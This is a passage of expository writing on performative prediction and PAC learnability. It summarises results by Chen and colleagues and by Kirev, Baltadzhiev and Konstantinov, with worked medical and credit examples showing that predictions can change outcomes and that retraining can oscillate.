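Chen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the bounds requires information about D(h), and suggest assuming a model of how people respond. In one such model, people's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each person can try to raise theirs by at most B to pass a cutoff. If the classifier that is best after deployment has error E on the old data, then the classifier that is best on the old data has an error after deployment at most √(2BE/3) above the lowest possible. With B = 0.1 and E = 0.06, the difference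 is at most 6.3 percentage points.

Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, go further and ask when a learner can find a nearly optimal classifier from old data alone. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A class is performatively PAC-learnable for a given kind of response if some algorithm, given enough examples from before deployment, finds a classifier that meets this condition with probability at least 1 − δ:

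PR(h) ≤ lowest performative risk in the class + ε

Here ε is the permitted error, not the sensitivity of the map. The learner knows how deployment transforms the data but doesn't know the original distribution.

Kirev and colleagues mainly study a response in which P(X) is fixed and each prediction changes the probability of Y = 1 linearly, from p to ap + b. The constants a and b may differ between the two predictions. The learner is given these constants, so it can estimate the performative risk of any classifier from the old examples. As a result, every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also performatively learnable.

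Suppose that telling patients their disease will progress raises the probability that it does from p to 0.6p + 0.4, while a favourable prediction has no effect. For a patient with p = 45 per cent, an ordinary classifier predicts no progression and is wrong 45 per cent of the time. Predicting progression raises the probability to 67 per cent, so that prediction is wrong only 33 per cent of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore predicts progression for every patient with p above 37.5 per cent, and its predictions make some of them sicker.

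If the learner knows the constants only roughly, more data cannot make up for it. Kirev and colleagues show that when the total uncertainty about them has width 0.2, any algorithm can face a problem where, with probability at least one half, its error exceeds the lowest possible by at least 0.05. They also extend the positive result to responses that change the features, provided that the change for each case depends only on that case and its prediction, and that no kind of case becomes more common by more than a fixed factor.

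If the response to predictions is known, endogenous shift can be predicted from old data, but retraining may still fail to find the optimum. In a simulation with credit data, Kirev and colleagues assumed that a prediction of default lowers an applicant's probability of default from p to 0.8p, while a prediction of repayment raises it to 0.48p + 0.52. An applicant with p = 50 per cent would then default with probability 40 per cent after the first prediction and 76 per cent after the second, so either prediction makes the opposite outcome more likely. Repeated retraining kept switching between two classifiers, while minimizing the estimated performative risk required no retraining.
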